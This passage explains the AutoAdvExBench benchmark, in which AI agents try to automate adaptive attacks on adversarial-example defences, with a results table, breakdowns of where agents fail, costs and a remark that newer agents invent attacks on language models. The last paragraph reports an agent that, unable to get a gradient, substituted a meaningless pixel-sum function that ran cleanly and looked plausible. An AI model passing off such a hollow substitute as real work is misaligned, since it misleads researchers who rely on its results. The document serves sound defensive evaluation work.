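Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own tuning. *AutoAdvExBench* tests how far AI agents can now automate them. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and has to return altered images. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

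The table combines results from the first version of March 2025 with those from the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences, so success on the exercises' tidy code was a poor predictor of success on real code.

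Most of the difficulty came before the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and computed usable gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack succeeded on 11. None of the models in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written in an old release of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that release didn't have.

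These models are now well out of date, so 37% is better read as a minimum for current agents. Newer agents have also invented attacks instead of just adapting known ones. They have written algorithms that outperform published attacks on language models, after being given a library of those attacks and a script to score new ideas.

Even in March 2025, an attack by an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, a detector's developers can reasonably run several before publishing. An attack that succeeds is a counterexample, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

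If all the automated attacks fail, the detector's makers need the same controls as for an attack written by a person. In one *AutoAdvExBench* run, the agent couldn't compute a component's gradient, so it wrote a substitute that returned the sum of the input pixels. The code ran without errors, and in a paper it might have passed for an ordinary smooth approximation. But the substitute gave no useful information about how to fool the defence, and a planted-example test would probably have exposed it.
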